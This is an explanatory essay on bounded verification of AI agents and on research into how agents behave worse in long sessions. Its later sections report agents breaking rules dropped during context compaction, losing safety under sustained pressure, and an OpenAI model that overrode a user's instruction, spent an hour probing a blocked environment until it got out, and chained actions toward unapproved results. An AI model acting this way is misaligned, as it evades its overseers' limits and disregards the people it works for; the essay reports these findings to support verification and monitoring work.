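# What bounded verification and testing establish about AI agents that run past the checked horizon

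## What a bounded check proves

Bounded verification checks a computer system for errors up to a stated number of steps. An engineer describes the system as a mathematical model, writes down what must never happen, and runs a program that searches every possible course of events in the model up to, say, 60 steps. If the search finds no violation, the engineer has proved only that none can occur in the model's first 60 steps. The best-known form, bounded model checking, comes from chip design. Armin Biere and others proposed it in 1999, and *Bounded Model Checking* (Biere, Cimatti and colleagues, 2003) reports that most relevant companies adopted it within three years, alongside older methods.

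Researchers have begun to apply the method to AI agents. An agent here is a language model joined to ordinary software, the *harness*, which gives the model its context (the text it reads before each decision), runs its tools and stores its state. Agents often run for far longer than anyone has checked. They also accumulate notes, files and summaries as they run, so step 400 may begin from a state that no run of 60 steps could produce. We can work out by logic what a check of the first 60 steps proves, but we have to measure whether agents behave worse late in a session.

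The *checked horizon*, also called the bound or depth, is the largest number of steps that a check covers. A *bounded verdict* is the statement that no violation occurs within that horizon, under the stated model and assumptions.

### States, steps and traces

A *state* is a description of everything the model includes about the system at one moment. A *step* is one action of the agent, such as a tool call, together with the change of state it causes. A *trace* is a sequence of states that begins in a permitted starting state and proceeds by permitted steps. A *session* is one continuous run of the agent, from its starting state until someone stops or resets it.

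For example, an agent might handle refunds for a shop. At each step it asks to refund a whole number from 0 to 10, and the total for the session must not exceed 500. The harness has a *gate* that admits or refuses each action before it takes effect. The gate admits a request only if the total so far plus the new amount is 500 or less.

The flaw is that the gate reads the running total from a copy in the agent's context, which can hold only a limited amount of text. After every 60 steps, the harness therefore performs *compaction*, which replaces the context with a shorter summary so that the session can continue. The summary leaves out the running total, so the copy goes back to zero even though the money has been spent.

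Three numbers describe the state: the true total, the copy, and the number of steps since the last compaction. All three start at zero. At each step the agent requests an amount *r*. If the copy plus *r* is at most 500, the harness pays *r*; otherwise it pays nothing, but the step still counts. The payment is added to both the total and the copy, and the step count rises by one. When the count reaches 60, the same step also resets the copy and the count to zero.

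This description omits the language model's reasoning, so the agent may request any amount in the range at any step. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (Metere, 2026) takes the same approach to real agents by treating the language model as an adversary that may attempt any tool call.

### Safety and liveness

A *safety* property requires that something bad never happens, for example that the total never exceeds 500. A *liveness* property requires that something good eventually happens, for example that every customer who asks for a refund eventually gets an answer. A bound on the number of steps affects the two differently.

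A finite trace is enough to violate a safety property. Once the total reaches 501, the session has broken the rule, whatever happens next. But no finite trace can establish that a waiting customer will never get an answer. If a request arrives at step 58 and the check stops at step 60 with no answer sent, the obligation is still pending, because the answer could come at step 61 or step 6,000.

*The Infinite, in Finite Time* (Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor, 2026) uses a logic that evaluates a property on the part of a run observed so far. The property is "true" if every infinite continuation satisfies it, "false" if none does, and "?" otherwise. The paper treats "?" as the absence of a truth value, not as a third truth value. The waiting customer gets a "?". The spending limit also gets one, less obviously, after 60 steps of a single run without a violation, because the run could still go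 over. Watching one run can refute a "never" claim or confirm an "eventually" claim, but it cannot normally confirm the first or refute the second.

Loops are the exception. Biere and colleagues point out that a finite trace can represent an infinite one if its last state leads back to an earlier state, because the system could then repeat the loop forever. In the refund model, sixty requests of 0 bring all three numbers back to zero, and the agent can repeat them endlessly without paying anybody. A bounded check can therefore refute the property "the agent eventually pays something". This is of limited use with real agents, because a log that only grows makes every state new, so the model never closes a loop unless the engineer leaves the log out.

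The usual remedy is to replace "eventually" with a deadline. In *Hints and Principles for Computer System Design* (2020), Butler Lampson remarks that "eventually" is seldom useful, and that returning a result within two seconds is a safety property, because a system violates it as soon as two seconds pass without a result. For an agent, "every request gets an answer within 20 steps" is also a safety property. However, a check to 60 steps can catch a missed deadline only for requests that arrived by step 40, because the deadlines for later requests fall after the search ends.

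Some checks of agents leave out liveness. *TraceFix* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) checks multi-agent coordination protocols for deadlocks and for two agents holding the same lock, but states that it does not check whether the agents are guaranteed to finish.

### The formula

Bounded model checking turns the search for a violation into a single logical formula. Three ingredients go into it. *I* is true of a state in which a session may start. *T* is true of a pair of states if one step leads from the first to the second. *P* is the safety property. For a bound of *k* steps the formula is

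I(s₀) ∧ T(s₀, s₁) ∧ T(s₁, s₂) ∧ … ∧ T(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ (¬P(s₀) ∨ ¬P(s₁) ∨ … ∨ ¬P(sₖ))

where ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not". In words: s₀ is a starting state, each state follows from the one before it, and at least one of the states breaks the property. For the refund agent, *I* fixes the three numbers at zero, *T* is the payment rule with its compaction clause, and *P* is "total ≤ 500". There are *k* copies of *T*, one for each step, and so the formula grows with the depth.

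The engineer hands the formula to a solver, a program that looks for values of the variables that make it true. A SAT solver handles true-or-false variables; an SMT solver also handles arithmetic and other data. In practice, the engineer starts at depth 0 and raises the bound one step at a time. *Functional Reduction to Speed Up Bounded Model Checking* (2025) explains that this is practical because the solver can reuse at each depth what it learned at earlier depths.

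Biere and colleagues work through a small example in which two processes share a resource. Each process has one bit, which is 1 while that process is using the resource. The state 11 is forbidden. From the starting state 00, either bit may change to 1 and then back. Biere and colleagues then add a faulty transition from 10 to 11. At *k* = 1 the formula has no solution, because one step from 00 leads only to 01 or 10, so the faulty system passes the check. At *k* = 2 the path 00, 10, 11 is a solution, so the system fails.

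If the formula is *satisfiable*, the solver has found a violation and can print it state by state. It is worth replaying this trace against the real system, because a model that permits more than the system does can produce violations that cannot actually occur. The result shows that a bad run exists in the model but not how likely that run is, and it may be very unusual.

If the formula is *unsatisfiable*, no trace of the model with *k* steps or fewer breaks the property. The algorithm in Tripakis's *Bounded Model Checking* (2019) reports this result as "Bad state unreachable up to *n* steps". According to *Software Verification with CPAchecker 3.0* (2024), which describes a program-analysis tool, a bounded model checker reports TRUE only if the bound covers every loop of the program to its end. If the bound falls short and the search finds no violation, the verdict is UNKNOWN.

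Metere applies the same reasoning to agent sessions, where the property is that every change an agent makes to the outside world matches an approved entry in the audit log. In the worked example, the solver Z3 finds the formula unsatisfiable at 100 tool calls. Metere concludes that no session of up to 100 calls violates the property and that longer sessions "are not covered". Metere estimates that a program can list every trace only up to about 8 calls with ten capabilities, which already makes some 210 million traces. A solver can check longer sessions because each contradiction it finds eliminates a whole family of traces at once.

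### The refund agent at 60 and at 61 steps

The refund formula is unsatisfiable at a bound of 60. Until the first compaction, at the end of step 60, every payment is added to both the total and the copy, so the two are equal whenever the gate checks a payment. The gate admits only payments that keep the copy at 500 or below, so the total also stays at 500 or below. The compaction changes the copy but not the total, so the state after step 60 is still within the limit.

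At a bound of 61 the solver finds a violation. One of the many it could print is the agent that asks for 10 every time:

| Steps | Request at each step | Copy when the gate decides | Payment at each step | True total at the end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1–50 | 10 | 0, rising to 490 | 10 | 500 |
| 51–60 | 10 | 500 | 0 | 500 |
| 61 | 10 | 0, after compaction | 10 | 510 |

The shortest violation has 61 steps. It requires only a total of at least 491 when compaction comes, so the agent need not be greedy. The total can also keep growing past 510, because the gate lets through up to 500 in each stretch of 60 steps, or 5,000 in a session of 600 steps.

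The state after step 60 already contains the fault, because the copy and the total no longer match. The check misses it because the property covers only the total. If the engineer had also required the copy to equal the total, the solver would have produced a counterexample at step 60, inside the checked horizon.

### Testing samples the runs

Engineers also test agents by running the real agent a number of times, up to some number of steps, and checking the results. A clean result means that none of the sampled runs went wrong. The refund agent has 11 possible requests at each step, so there are about 3 × 10⁶² sequences of 60 requests. The formula covers all of these sequences, while testing can cover only a tiny fraction of them.

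Random tests can miss a violation even when they run long enough to reach it. If each test lasts 61 steps and draws every request uniformly at random from 0 to 10, the requests add up to 305 on average, and the probability that a run breaks the limit is below 10⁻¹⁵. A million such tests would be expected to find nothing, although the solver finds the violation with certainty at the same depth. A tester who thinks of requesting 10 every time finds it on the first attempt, provided the run reaches step 61. Xia and colleagues describe the same hazard for groups of agents, where a protocol can succeed in every observed run and still stall when the agents act in an untested order.

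Testing has one advantage over a solver because it runs the actual agent, including its compaction routine, while the solver checks only what the engineer put into *T*.

### What else the verdict depends on

The number of steps is one of several conditions on a bounded proof, though it is often the only one that appears in the headline. In *Small Harnesses, Default Checks, Limited Coverage*, Kolyakov, Calvo and colleagues (2026) attach two subscripts to their version of the formula, one for the bounds on execution and one for the model of the environment, because a proof holds only relative to both. They studied 2,005 bounded proofs in 24 open-source projects. Of these proofs, 63 per cent restrict the inputs, 54 per cent set bounds on loops, and 31.2 per cent replace at least one of the program's functions with a simplified stand-in. The median proof covers 98 per cent of the code within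 its own scope, but coverage of the whole project falls as projects grow. They also found 35 proof drivers whose stated property contained an error.

*Input size.* Kolyakov and colleagues give the example of a proof about a function that adds one to a number, which assumes the number is below 100 and establishes nothing for larger inputs. A proof about an agent can depend on a similar unstated assumption about message length. In the refund model, compaction happens after 60 steps, which presupposes messages of ordinary length. If a customer pastes in a long document, the context may fill up by step 40 and the harness may compact early. An agent that asks for 10 every time has then paid 400, the copy restarts from zero, and the total reaches 510 at step 51. This violation falls within the checked horizon of 60 steps, but the proof doesn't rule it out. The proof is still correct about its model,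 which doesn't include early compaction.

*Environment model.* An engineer who leaves compaction out of the model gets a clean verdict at every depth, whether 60 or 60,000. This kind of omission is probably the most dangerous for agents, because *T* has to summarise software, documents and people, and engineers increasingly have language models write it. In *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5 translate written plans into formal models and then checked the models. The verdicts matched the known answers in 95.9 per cent of the cases that produced a verdict, but some models passed verification without fully reflecting what the plan meant. In *MANTRA*, Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026) sensibly avoid treating the world model as ground truth. They have a language model write the compliance rules and the world model separately, and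 a solver then looks for tool-call traces, up to a preset length, on which the two disagree. This check can still miss a mistake that both share.

Xia and colleagues' experiments give some idea of how large the gap between model and reality can be. All 48 of their protocols passed the check for deadlock. In one comparison, 14.1 per cent of agent runs with verified protocols still ended in deadlock or endless unproductive activity, against 31.1 per cent with unverified ones. The check helped, but the software that supervised the agents did not force them to follow the verified order of steps, and they departed from it.

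*Number of agents.* A proof about one agent does not extend to two. Suppose the shop adds a second refund agent with its own context and its own copy of the total. Together the two agents can pay out 510 in 51 steps while each copy stays well below 500. Xia and colleagues fixed the number of agents in each task, from three to seven, and limited the length of the message queues. They made the queue limit part of the property, so an overflow counts as a violation rather than silently dropping out of the search. Exhaustive checks need such limits because the number of states grows very quickly. One task with seven agents required a search through 7.7 million states.

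The proof in the refund example still holds if a newer language model replaces the old one, as long as the harness stays the same, because the formal model lets the agent request any amount. A proof about how one particular language model chooses its actions isn't guaranteed to hold for another. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) presents a tool for proofs of that kind, in tasks such as driving a taxi that must not run out of fuel, and its users verify each new release afresh. The tool also requires an agent that picks each action from the current state alone, which agents in long sessions rarely do.

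### The claim at 60 steps

Nothing follows from the clean check about step 61. It does not even follow that a violation there is unlikely, because the search counts no frequencies and the solver never looked at that step. To go further, an engineer needs an additional argument, for instance that 60 steps reach a completeness threshold, a depth at which a clean check rules out violations at any length, or that safety passes from each stretch of steps to the next, as in k-induction. For the refund agent every such argument must fail, since the violation exists. What the engineer may write in the file after a clean check to 60 is this:

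In the following model, no sequence of 60 or fewer steps brings the session total above 500. The model has one agent, and the session total and the agent's copy of it both start at zero. At each step, the agent requests a whole number from 0 to 10 and passes the request through the gate as described. The agent undergoes compaction at the end of step 60.

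## How agents change as a session gets longer

Experiments on whether agents behave worse late in a session have so far produced results that vary a good deal by set-up.

A session can be "longer" in several senses. In *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) distinguish between the number of actions a task needs, the amount of text a model can read at once, and whether information persists between steps or sessions. An agent can take 500 steps with a short context if the software running it keeps summarising the earlier steps. Another agent may read several hundred thousand *tokens* (the word fragments in which models process text) before its first step. These two agents may fail for different reasons.

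### What builds up in a session

A coding agent moving a company's records to a new database might add 800 tokens of commands and results to its context at each step. If the harness compacts the context at 160,000 tokens, a 60-step test ends at 48,000 tokens and never triggers a compaction. In a real session, the first compaction comes after 200 steps. By step 500, the agent is working from a second summary, written partly from the first, and may no longer have the user's original wording.

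The agent's notes also go out of date. If the agent notes at step 80 that a table has 12 columns and adds a thirteenth at step 300, it may still act on the old note at step 500. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites tests in which memory stores that only added entries did worse than no memory once earlier facts had reversed, while stores that withdrew contradicted entries stayed accurate.

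Permissions can widen in a similar way. Suppose the user approves deleting one test table at step 90, but the agent records only that the user approves of deleting tables. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* calls it *authority collapse* when a memory keeps a claim but drops the limits its source placed on it. This happened in 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model. The resulting unauthorised actions stopped when the memory system labelled each entry with its authority.

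An early mistake can stay in the files and affect later work. If the agent converts dates wrongly at step 120, every later step that uses those dates may be correct in itself and still produce a wrong result. By step 500, the agent may also have read many emails, web pages, code comments and reports from other agents, and some of their authors may want things that the user does not. A 60-step test has room for only a few such messages.

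All of this is part of the state at the start of step 500. A tester can save the state of a long session and start short tests from it, but has to choose which of the very many possible late states to save.

### Success on longer tasks

In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) measured how a task's length affects an agent's chance of completing it. The study, a single-author preprint from September 2026, covers 10,664 runs by nine models on synthetic tasks of five lengths, from 2 to 32 dependent steps. In three of the four tasks, the agent receives a series of operations and reports the final result: it keeps account balances, tracks one variable through successive assignments, or applies edits to a short string. In the fourth, the agent uses tools to follow a hidden chain for a required number of hops, inspecting each point to learn where the next one is. A program checks every answer,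 so the results don't depend on a language model's judgement.

Success on the tool task fell steeply with length:

| Model | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 100% | 87% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 100% | 67% | 27% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 93% | 67% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 100% | 20% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 7% | 13% | 33% |
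| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 73% | 7% | 13% |
| Claude-3-Haiku | 100% | 47% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 20% | 53% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Seven of the nine models solved the task every time at 2 steps, and none solved it in more than a third of attempts at 16. Qwen2.5-72B also solved it every time at 4 steps, so a tester who stopped there would have missed its later fall to 13 per cent. The individual figures are rough. Each probably comes from 15 attempts, since all are multiples of one fifteenth after rounding, and a few rise with length, as Qwen2.5-7B's does from 7 to 33 per cent. But chance does not plausibly explain Qwen2.5-72B's drop from 15 successes to 2.

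Success rates would fall as sessions got longer even if agents never got worse. If each step succeeds with a fixed probability of 0.95, an agent gets through ten steps 60 per cent of the time and through fifty steps 8 per cent of the time. A curve of this shape fit best in 28 of Mittal's 36 combinations of model and task.

However, accuracy at individual steps also fell within the longer runs, from 0.58 in the first third to 0.44 in the last. Mittal concludes that the *hazard* rises. The hazard is the probability that an agent fails at a given step if it has not failed before. The figures may not establish this, because they appear to include steps after the first error. First errors tended to occur about a third of the way through, and agents rarely recovered from them. An agent with a constant hazard would show a similar decline, because more of its late steps would follow a mistake.

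Mittal also tried to separate the effect of the number of steps from that of context length. In one version of the three simpler tasks, the agent took the same number of steps but saw only a shortened history. Each doubling of the number of steps cut the odds of success by about 50 per cent, against about 36 per cent with the full history. A shorter context should have helped if long contexts were the main problem, but the shortening also removed the agent's own earlier reasoning, which it may have needed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of context length. In a third version, the agent received all the operations in a single message. It did worse from the start, but its success declined with task length at nearly the same rate as with the full history.

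The nine models are much less capable than the leading ones of late 2026. The study also measures success rather than safety, so an agent that fails at step 16 may only have lost track of where it was in the task.

### Long runs that kept their performance

Newer models have held up better on more realistic work. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave agents three kinds of task that can take hours: reproducing a machine-learning paper, rebuilding a command-line program from scratch, and training a small language model. They kept the harness the same and varied how full the context could get before compaction, from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. The two OpenAI models averaged 15 to 28 compactions per run at the lowest setting and two or fewer at the highest. If each compaction lowered performance, scores should have been lower at the 160,000-token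 setting.

The setting made no measurable difference for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, both of which can read a million tokens at once. GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a smaller context, scored 0.38 on reproducing papers at the lowest setting and about 0.60 from 260,000 tokens upwards. Its scores for rebuilding programs stayed roughly flat, and scores on the training task varied too much to support a conclusion about any model. Salle and colleagues also compared five methods of compaction and found none that beat asking the model to summarise its own work. Even saving the whole old context to a file that the agent could consult brought no improvement.

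They attribute this to each task's fixed goal and to the agent's progress being on disk. After a compaction, the agent can open its files to see what it has done, and it can run the program to find and correct faults. Mittal's string-editing task didn't allow such corrections, because one wrong edit early on spoiled everything after it. This difference may explain much of the disagreement between the two studies, though they also used different models.

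The experiment by Salle and colleagues was small, with three papers, two programs and two runs per task at each setting. It also compared runs with many compactions to runs with few, rather than early steps to late ones, so an agent could have become more careless towards the end of every run without affecting the comparison.

*An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents* (Nijkamp, Pakhomov and colleagues, 2026) describes a ten-day project in which Salesforce researchers had an agent reproduce a published result in reinforcement learning, with a person checking in once a day. The agent's main process woke 211 times and went through 47 context resets. It resumed from files each time, because the design required everything important to be saved outside the context. Separate files held the plan, the person's standing decisions and the rules for stopping each experiment. Before important stages,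 a separate model session with no memory of the conversation reviewed the plan and evidence. The researchers report that the agent kept track of the project through every reset.

In one respect the agent's work improved as the project went on. A worker process that should have watched a running job ended its turn too early, and a rule against this was added to every worker's instructions. When it happened again, the rule was turned into a check in the harness that prevented such a worker from stopping, and the failure did not recur. Rules and checks added during a session can therefore make later steps safer. Nijkamp and colleagues call the project an existence proof rather than a benchmark. They ran and assessed it themselves, and the agent referred 25 matters to the person in charge.

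### Rules lost in compaction

An agent can lose a rule without its task score dropping. Salle and colleagues used a program-building task with three rules against cheating: the agent must not copy the original program, must not use the internet, and must write an original implementation. The rules appeared only in the user's first message, so they survived a compaction only if the summary repeated them. On average, about one of the three was missing after the first compaction and about two after the tenth.

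The same tendency appeared in records of real sessions between users and coding agents, where compaction dropped instructions about how to work and what to leave alone roughly six times as often as descriptions of what to build. A likely reason is that an agent can often work out a missing feature from half-finished code, while an instruction such as "don't touch the billing module" isn't recorded in the files.

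*Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) tests whether user constraints, such as an instruction not to delete emails before the user confirms, survive compaction. It used 750 cases for each compaction condition, and on average only about 17 per cent of the constraints survived. Salle and colleagues point out that most of the models in that test were open-weight models, which anyone can download, and had fairly small contexts. The test also simulated compaction by cutting sessions off at 100,000 tokens. A separate pass that extracted the constraints before summarising preserved most of them.

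Shortening the context need not remove the user's constraints. A harness can replace old tool results with placeholders and leave the user's instructions unchanged. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* attributes the loss of constraints to rewriting the context. It also cites an experiment in which agents with placeholders solved as many programming problems as agents with summaries, at lower cost.

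Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, measured whether agents break rules that compaction has dropped from their context. Each of nine scenarios gives the agent a rule, such as never to email anyone outside the company, then a series of harmless tasks, and then a request that would break the rule. The experiment covered seven models and 1,323 episodes under various conditions. No model broke the rule while it remained in the context. After one compaction, the models broke it in 30 per cent of episodes. A separate model checked whether many of the summaries had kept the rule. Agents never broke the rule when the summary had kept it, but broke it in 38 per cent of the episodes where the summary had dropped it.

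Models varied widely around this average. After compaction, DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi-K2.5 each broke the rule in 59 per cent of episodes, Gemini 3.5 Flash broke it in 4 per cent, and GLM-5.1 never broke it. GLM-5.1 did well because of its summaries. When Chen gave it summaries written by DeepSeek-V4 instead, it broke the rule 53 per cent of the time on a smaller set of tasks.

The effect of compaction also depended on the type of rule and its location. Compaction raised violations of company-specific rules by 50 percentage points but violations of general safety norms by only 6, because models often refuse requests that would break those norms even without a rule. Violations did not increase when the rule was in the system message, which contains the operator's standing instructions and which many harnesses do not compact.

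A test that ended before the first compaction would have recorded no violations by any of the seven models, much as the check of the refund agent found none at 60 steps. The 30 per cent figure is not an estimate for agents in ordinary use, because Chen forced the summaries to be very short. When the limit was 300 words, the violation rate was 7 per cent. The results also do not show the effect of very long contexts without compaction, because the uncompacted comparison had only about 5,900 tokens.

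### Safety over longer conversations

Agents can also behave less safely in a longer session when someone keeps pressing them. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 180 scenarios, once with a limit of 4 turns and again with a limit of 10. A turn is one message to the agent and the agent's response. In each scenario, another model played someone who pressed the agent to go beyond its task, for example to close a building permit while an inspection was outstanding. The tools were simulated, and GPT-5.4 judged whether each episode was unsafe.

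| Type of risk | Scenarios | Unsafe with up to 4 turns | Unsafe with up to 10 turns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Long-horizon instability | 35 | 62.9% | 80.0% |
| Objective drift | 35 | 62.9% | 62.9% |
| Other 14 types together | 110 | 30.9% | 35.5% |
| All | 180 | 43.3% | 49.4% |

Long-horizon instability, where agents become unreliable as errors pile up over several actions, rose the most. The reported p-value of 0.031 implies that six of its 35 scenarios changed from safe to unsafe and none changed the other way. Across all 180 scenarios, the p-value of 0.035 implies that 17 became unsafe and 6 became safe. Some of these changes are probably ordinary variation between runs, and human reviewers agreed with the judge only 78 per cent of the time in a separate check.

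Objective drift, often called goal drift, is the gradual replacement of the original goal by a different one. Jia and colleagues expected it to be sensitive to session length, so they added extra scenarios of this type, but it did not increase. Ten turns may be too few to show an increase, or most of the agents that were going to drift may have done so by the fourth turn. Some evidence supports the second explanation. In an analysis of 170 unsafe episodes, the first unsafe behaviour came within two turns in 54.7 per cent of all cases and in 8 of the 13 cases of drift. Short tests can therefore find many of these failures if they apply the right pressure.

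Salmani and Lewis (2026) studied much longer exchanges in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, though they tested chat models without tools. One copy of a model played a user who kept pursuing a harmful request, and another copy replied. They used three open-weight models and two requests, one for specialised medical advice and one for dangerous information about weapons. Depending on the model and the request, a safety classifier judged 85 to 100 per cent of first replies safe. The range fell to 38 to 61 per cent at the sixth reply and 15 to 44 per cent at the 51st. Most of the decline came within the first six replies, which a fairly short test could have covered.

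The classifier judged more of the user's messages safe as the conversation went on, while the model's replies kept getting worse. This suggests that the accumulated history contributes to the decline, although a mild message can still pursue a harmful aim. Salmani and Lewis don't claim that length alone is responsible. Every conversation had a hostile user, so we can infer little from the rates about long sessions with an ordinary one.

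*When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues, 2025) tested how context length affects refusals. Agents were given harmful and harmless tasks, with the context padded by up to 200,000 tokens of other text, such as random tokens, fiction or encyclopedia articles. With random padding, the effect differed by model. GPT-4.1-nano refused about 5 per cent of harmful tasks without padding and about 40 per cent at 200,000 tokens. Grok 4 Fast's refusal rate fell from about 80 per cent, though the paper gives the final rate as about 10 per cent in one place and about half the original rate in another. GPT-5's refusal rate stayed high and steady.

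These changes don't necessarily mean more or less harm. By 200,000 tokens, Grok 4 Fast could no longer complete even the harmless tasks, so it was unlikely to complete the harmful ones. GPT-4.1-nano's success on harmless tasks fell by half, and Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that some of the extra refusals were unrelated to safety training. The padding also differs from the record of an agent's own work, so a model that performs poorly with 200,000 random tokens may do better with as many tokens of its own commands and results.

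### A long-running model at OpenAI

Some failures appear late because the agent keeps trying. OpenAI's post *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes limited internal use of a model designed to work on its own for very long periods. The model took unwanted actions that the existing evaluations had not captured, and OpenAI paused access to it.

In one case, the user had told the model to share its results only on an internal channel, but the benchmark's instructions asked participants to publish theirs on a public site. The model followed the benchmark's instructions. Earlier models had given up when the environment blocked outside access, but this one spent an hour looking for a weakness and got through. A test that stopped after half an hour would have recorded an agent that stayed within its limits. In another case, the model took a series of actions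 that could each look acceptable but together led towards a result its users would not have approved. Safeguards that judge one action at a time can miss this.

Forgetting also contributed. OpenAI found that its models were "worse at remembering instructions on long rollouts" (long runs), and that training them to remember produced a model that stayed aligned for longer. It also turned the incidents into new evaluations and added a monitor that reviews the whole course of a session and can pause it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and it judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. It then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the following weeks. The post gives no failure rates or session count, so outsiders cannot tell how quickly the risk grew with session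 length or how much of it remains.

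## Depths at which a bounded check becomes a full proof

A *completeness threshold* is a number of steps such that, if no violation occurs within that many steps, none occurs in a run of any length. Every model with finitely many states has one for properties of the form "this never happens", because the system eventually has no new states to reach.

We can find such a depth for the refund agent if we remove compaction. The copy of the total in the agent's context then always equals the true total, and the count of steps since the last compaction is no longer needed, so the total alone describes the state. It starts at 0, rises by up to 10 at each step, and can take any of the 501 values from 0 to 500.

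### The two diameters

Each reachable state has a minimum number of steps needed to reach it. The largest of these minimums is the *reachability diameter*. The refund agent needs one step for a total of 10, two for a total of 20 and 50 for any total from 491 to 500, so its reachability diameter is 50. The agent can get to every reachable state within 50 steps, so a check to 50 would find any that broke the rule. A check to 49 is not enough for every property, since "the total never reaches 500" passes at 49 and fails at 50.

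The *recurrence diameter* is the length of the longest path from a starting state that never visits the same state twice. An agent that always requests 1 passes through every total from 0 to 500 in 500 steps. No path without a repeat can be longer, because there are only 501 totals, so the recurrence diameter is 500. The recurrence diameter is never smaller than the reachability diameter, because the shortest path to a state never repeats a state. A check to 500 steps that finds no violation is therefore also a full proof, though it goes ten times deeper than necessary.

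Engineers use the larger number, the recurrence diameter, because it is easier to compute. Biere and colleagues explain that confirming a reachability diameter of 50 means showing that every state reached by a path of 51 steps can also be reached by a path of at most 50. An ordinary SAT solver can only check whether something exists, so it can't directly handle a claim that combines "for every" with "there exists". To find the recurrence diameter, the engineer only has to check whether there is a path of *i* steps whose states are all different, and raise *i* until there is none. The formula gets large because it compares every pair of states. For the refund agent, the check first finds no such path at 501 steps, where the formula contains 125,751 pairs.

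The gap between the two numbers can be far wider. In a model with a million states where any state can follow any other, the reachability diameter is 1 and the recurrence diameter is 999,999. Sometimes both numbers are too large for a solver to reach. *Linear Encodings of Bounded LTL Model Checking* (Biere, Heljanko and colleagues, 2006) gives the example of a binary counter, which needs exponentially many steps before it repeats. A 30-bit counter goes through more than a billion states. In 2003, by comparison, solvers usually couldn't get beyond about 80 steps on typical hardware designs. But Biere and colleagues also describe research that analysed circuit structure and found many circuits with a diameter of only about 20.

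A log that grows at every step would make both diameters infinite. The engineer has to keep the log in the model if the gate reads it, but can safely leave it out if only the agent does, because the model already lets the agent request anything.

### Why the smallest threshold is hard to find

The reachability diameter is a sufficient depth for proving any "never" property of a model. A single property may have a much smaller threshold, but finding the smallest threshold amounts to solving the original verification problem.

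If the system is safe, the smallest threshold is 0, because the conclusion "no violation occurs at any length" is true however little we check. If the system is unsafe, the smallest threshold is the length of the shortest violation, because any shallower check would miss it. For the refund agent with compaction, this length is 61. Computing that number would already show that the agent can break the limit, since a safe agent would have a threshold of 0. Engineers therefore look for an upper estimate, such as a diameter, that they can compute without knowing whether the property holds.

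They can also build up the set of reachable states directly. After one step, the refund agent without compaction can have any total from 0 to 10, and after two steps any total from 0 to 20. Step 51 adds no new states, so the search has found every reachable state and can stop. This method works without knowing the diameter in advance, but it requires storing the states.

### Liveness needs more

Checking to these diameters is not enough to prove liveness properties. Suppose the agent must now request at least 1 each time, and the property is that the total eventually exceeds 490. The property is true, because the gate admits every request until then and so the total keeps rising. The reachability diameter is still 50, but an agent that always requests 1 has paid only 50 by step 50 and does not exceed 490 until step 491. The reachability diameter is too small a bound because it measures only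 the shortest path to each state, and a proof must follow even the slowest run until the total exceeds 490.

In a finite model, a counterexample to a liveness property can be a path that enters a loop and never reaches the good event. The shortest path to the loop may not be a counterexample, because it may pass through the good event.

Biere and colleagues combine two searches. One looks for a loop that avoids the good event, and the other checks whether every run of *k* steps has already met it. In any finite model, one of them must succeed once *k* is large enough, but the engineer doesn't know in advance how large that is. A transformation in *Linear Encodings of Bounded LTL Model Checking* builds the search for loops into the model. A liveness violation then becomes a bad state that the enlarged system can reach, so the methods for "never" properties also apply.

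### Loops and arrays in software

A program's diameter is rarely known, so software checkers bound its loops instead. To check a loop to a depth of 20, the checker replaces it with 20 copies of its body. It can then add an *unwinding assertion* after the last copy that the loop has finished. The solver searches for a run that violates this assertion, as it would for any other property. A violation means that the bound is too small. If there is none, no run goes round the loop more than 20 times, so the 20 copies cover everything the loop can do.

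Suppose the shop's harness has a function that adds up a batch of refunds. If the harness rejects batches of more than 20, the assertion holds at 20. If batches can be any size, the assertion fails at every bound. It usually fails for an agent's main loop too, because the loop continues until the task is done. If the harness stopped every session after 200 steps, 200 would be a completeness threshold for a session, provided each session began from the starting state in the model. Files left by an earlier session could break that condition.

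Input size is a separate limit. *Semi-Automated Modular Formal Verification of Critical Software* (Reinhard, 2024) explains that tools such as CBMC, a widely used checker for C programs, require the user to bound both input size and depth.

For some simple programs, one well-chosen size is enough. Reinhard, Fasse and Jacobs (2023), in *Completeness Thresholds for Memory Safety of Array Traversing Programs*, study programs that step through an array, a numbered row of memory cells. If the array has *s* cells, numbered from 0 to *s* − 1, the program has this form:

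for *i* from *L* to *s* − *R*: read cell *i* + *Z*

*L*, *R* and *Z* are fixed whole numbers. The program makes an error if it reads a cell outside the array. If *s* is smaller than *L* + *R*, the loop never runs, so it makes no error. Otherwise, only two errors are possible. The first read is too low if *L* + *Z* is below 0, and the last read is too high if *s* − *R* + *Z* is at least *s*, which simplifies to *Z* ≥ *R*. Neither condition depends on the size *s*, so if the program is safe for any one size of at least *L* + *R*, it is safe for all sizes.

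A faulty program can pass if the arrays checked are too small. With *L* = 0, *R* = 2 and *Z* = 2, the program passes for arrays of 0 and 1 cells because its loop never starts. With 2 cells, it tries to read cell 2, which doesn't exist.

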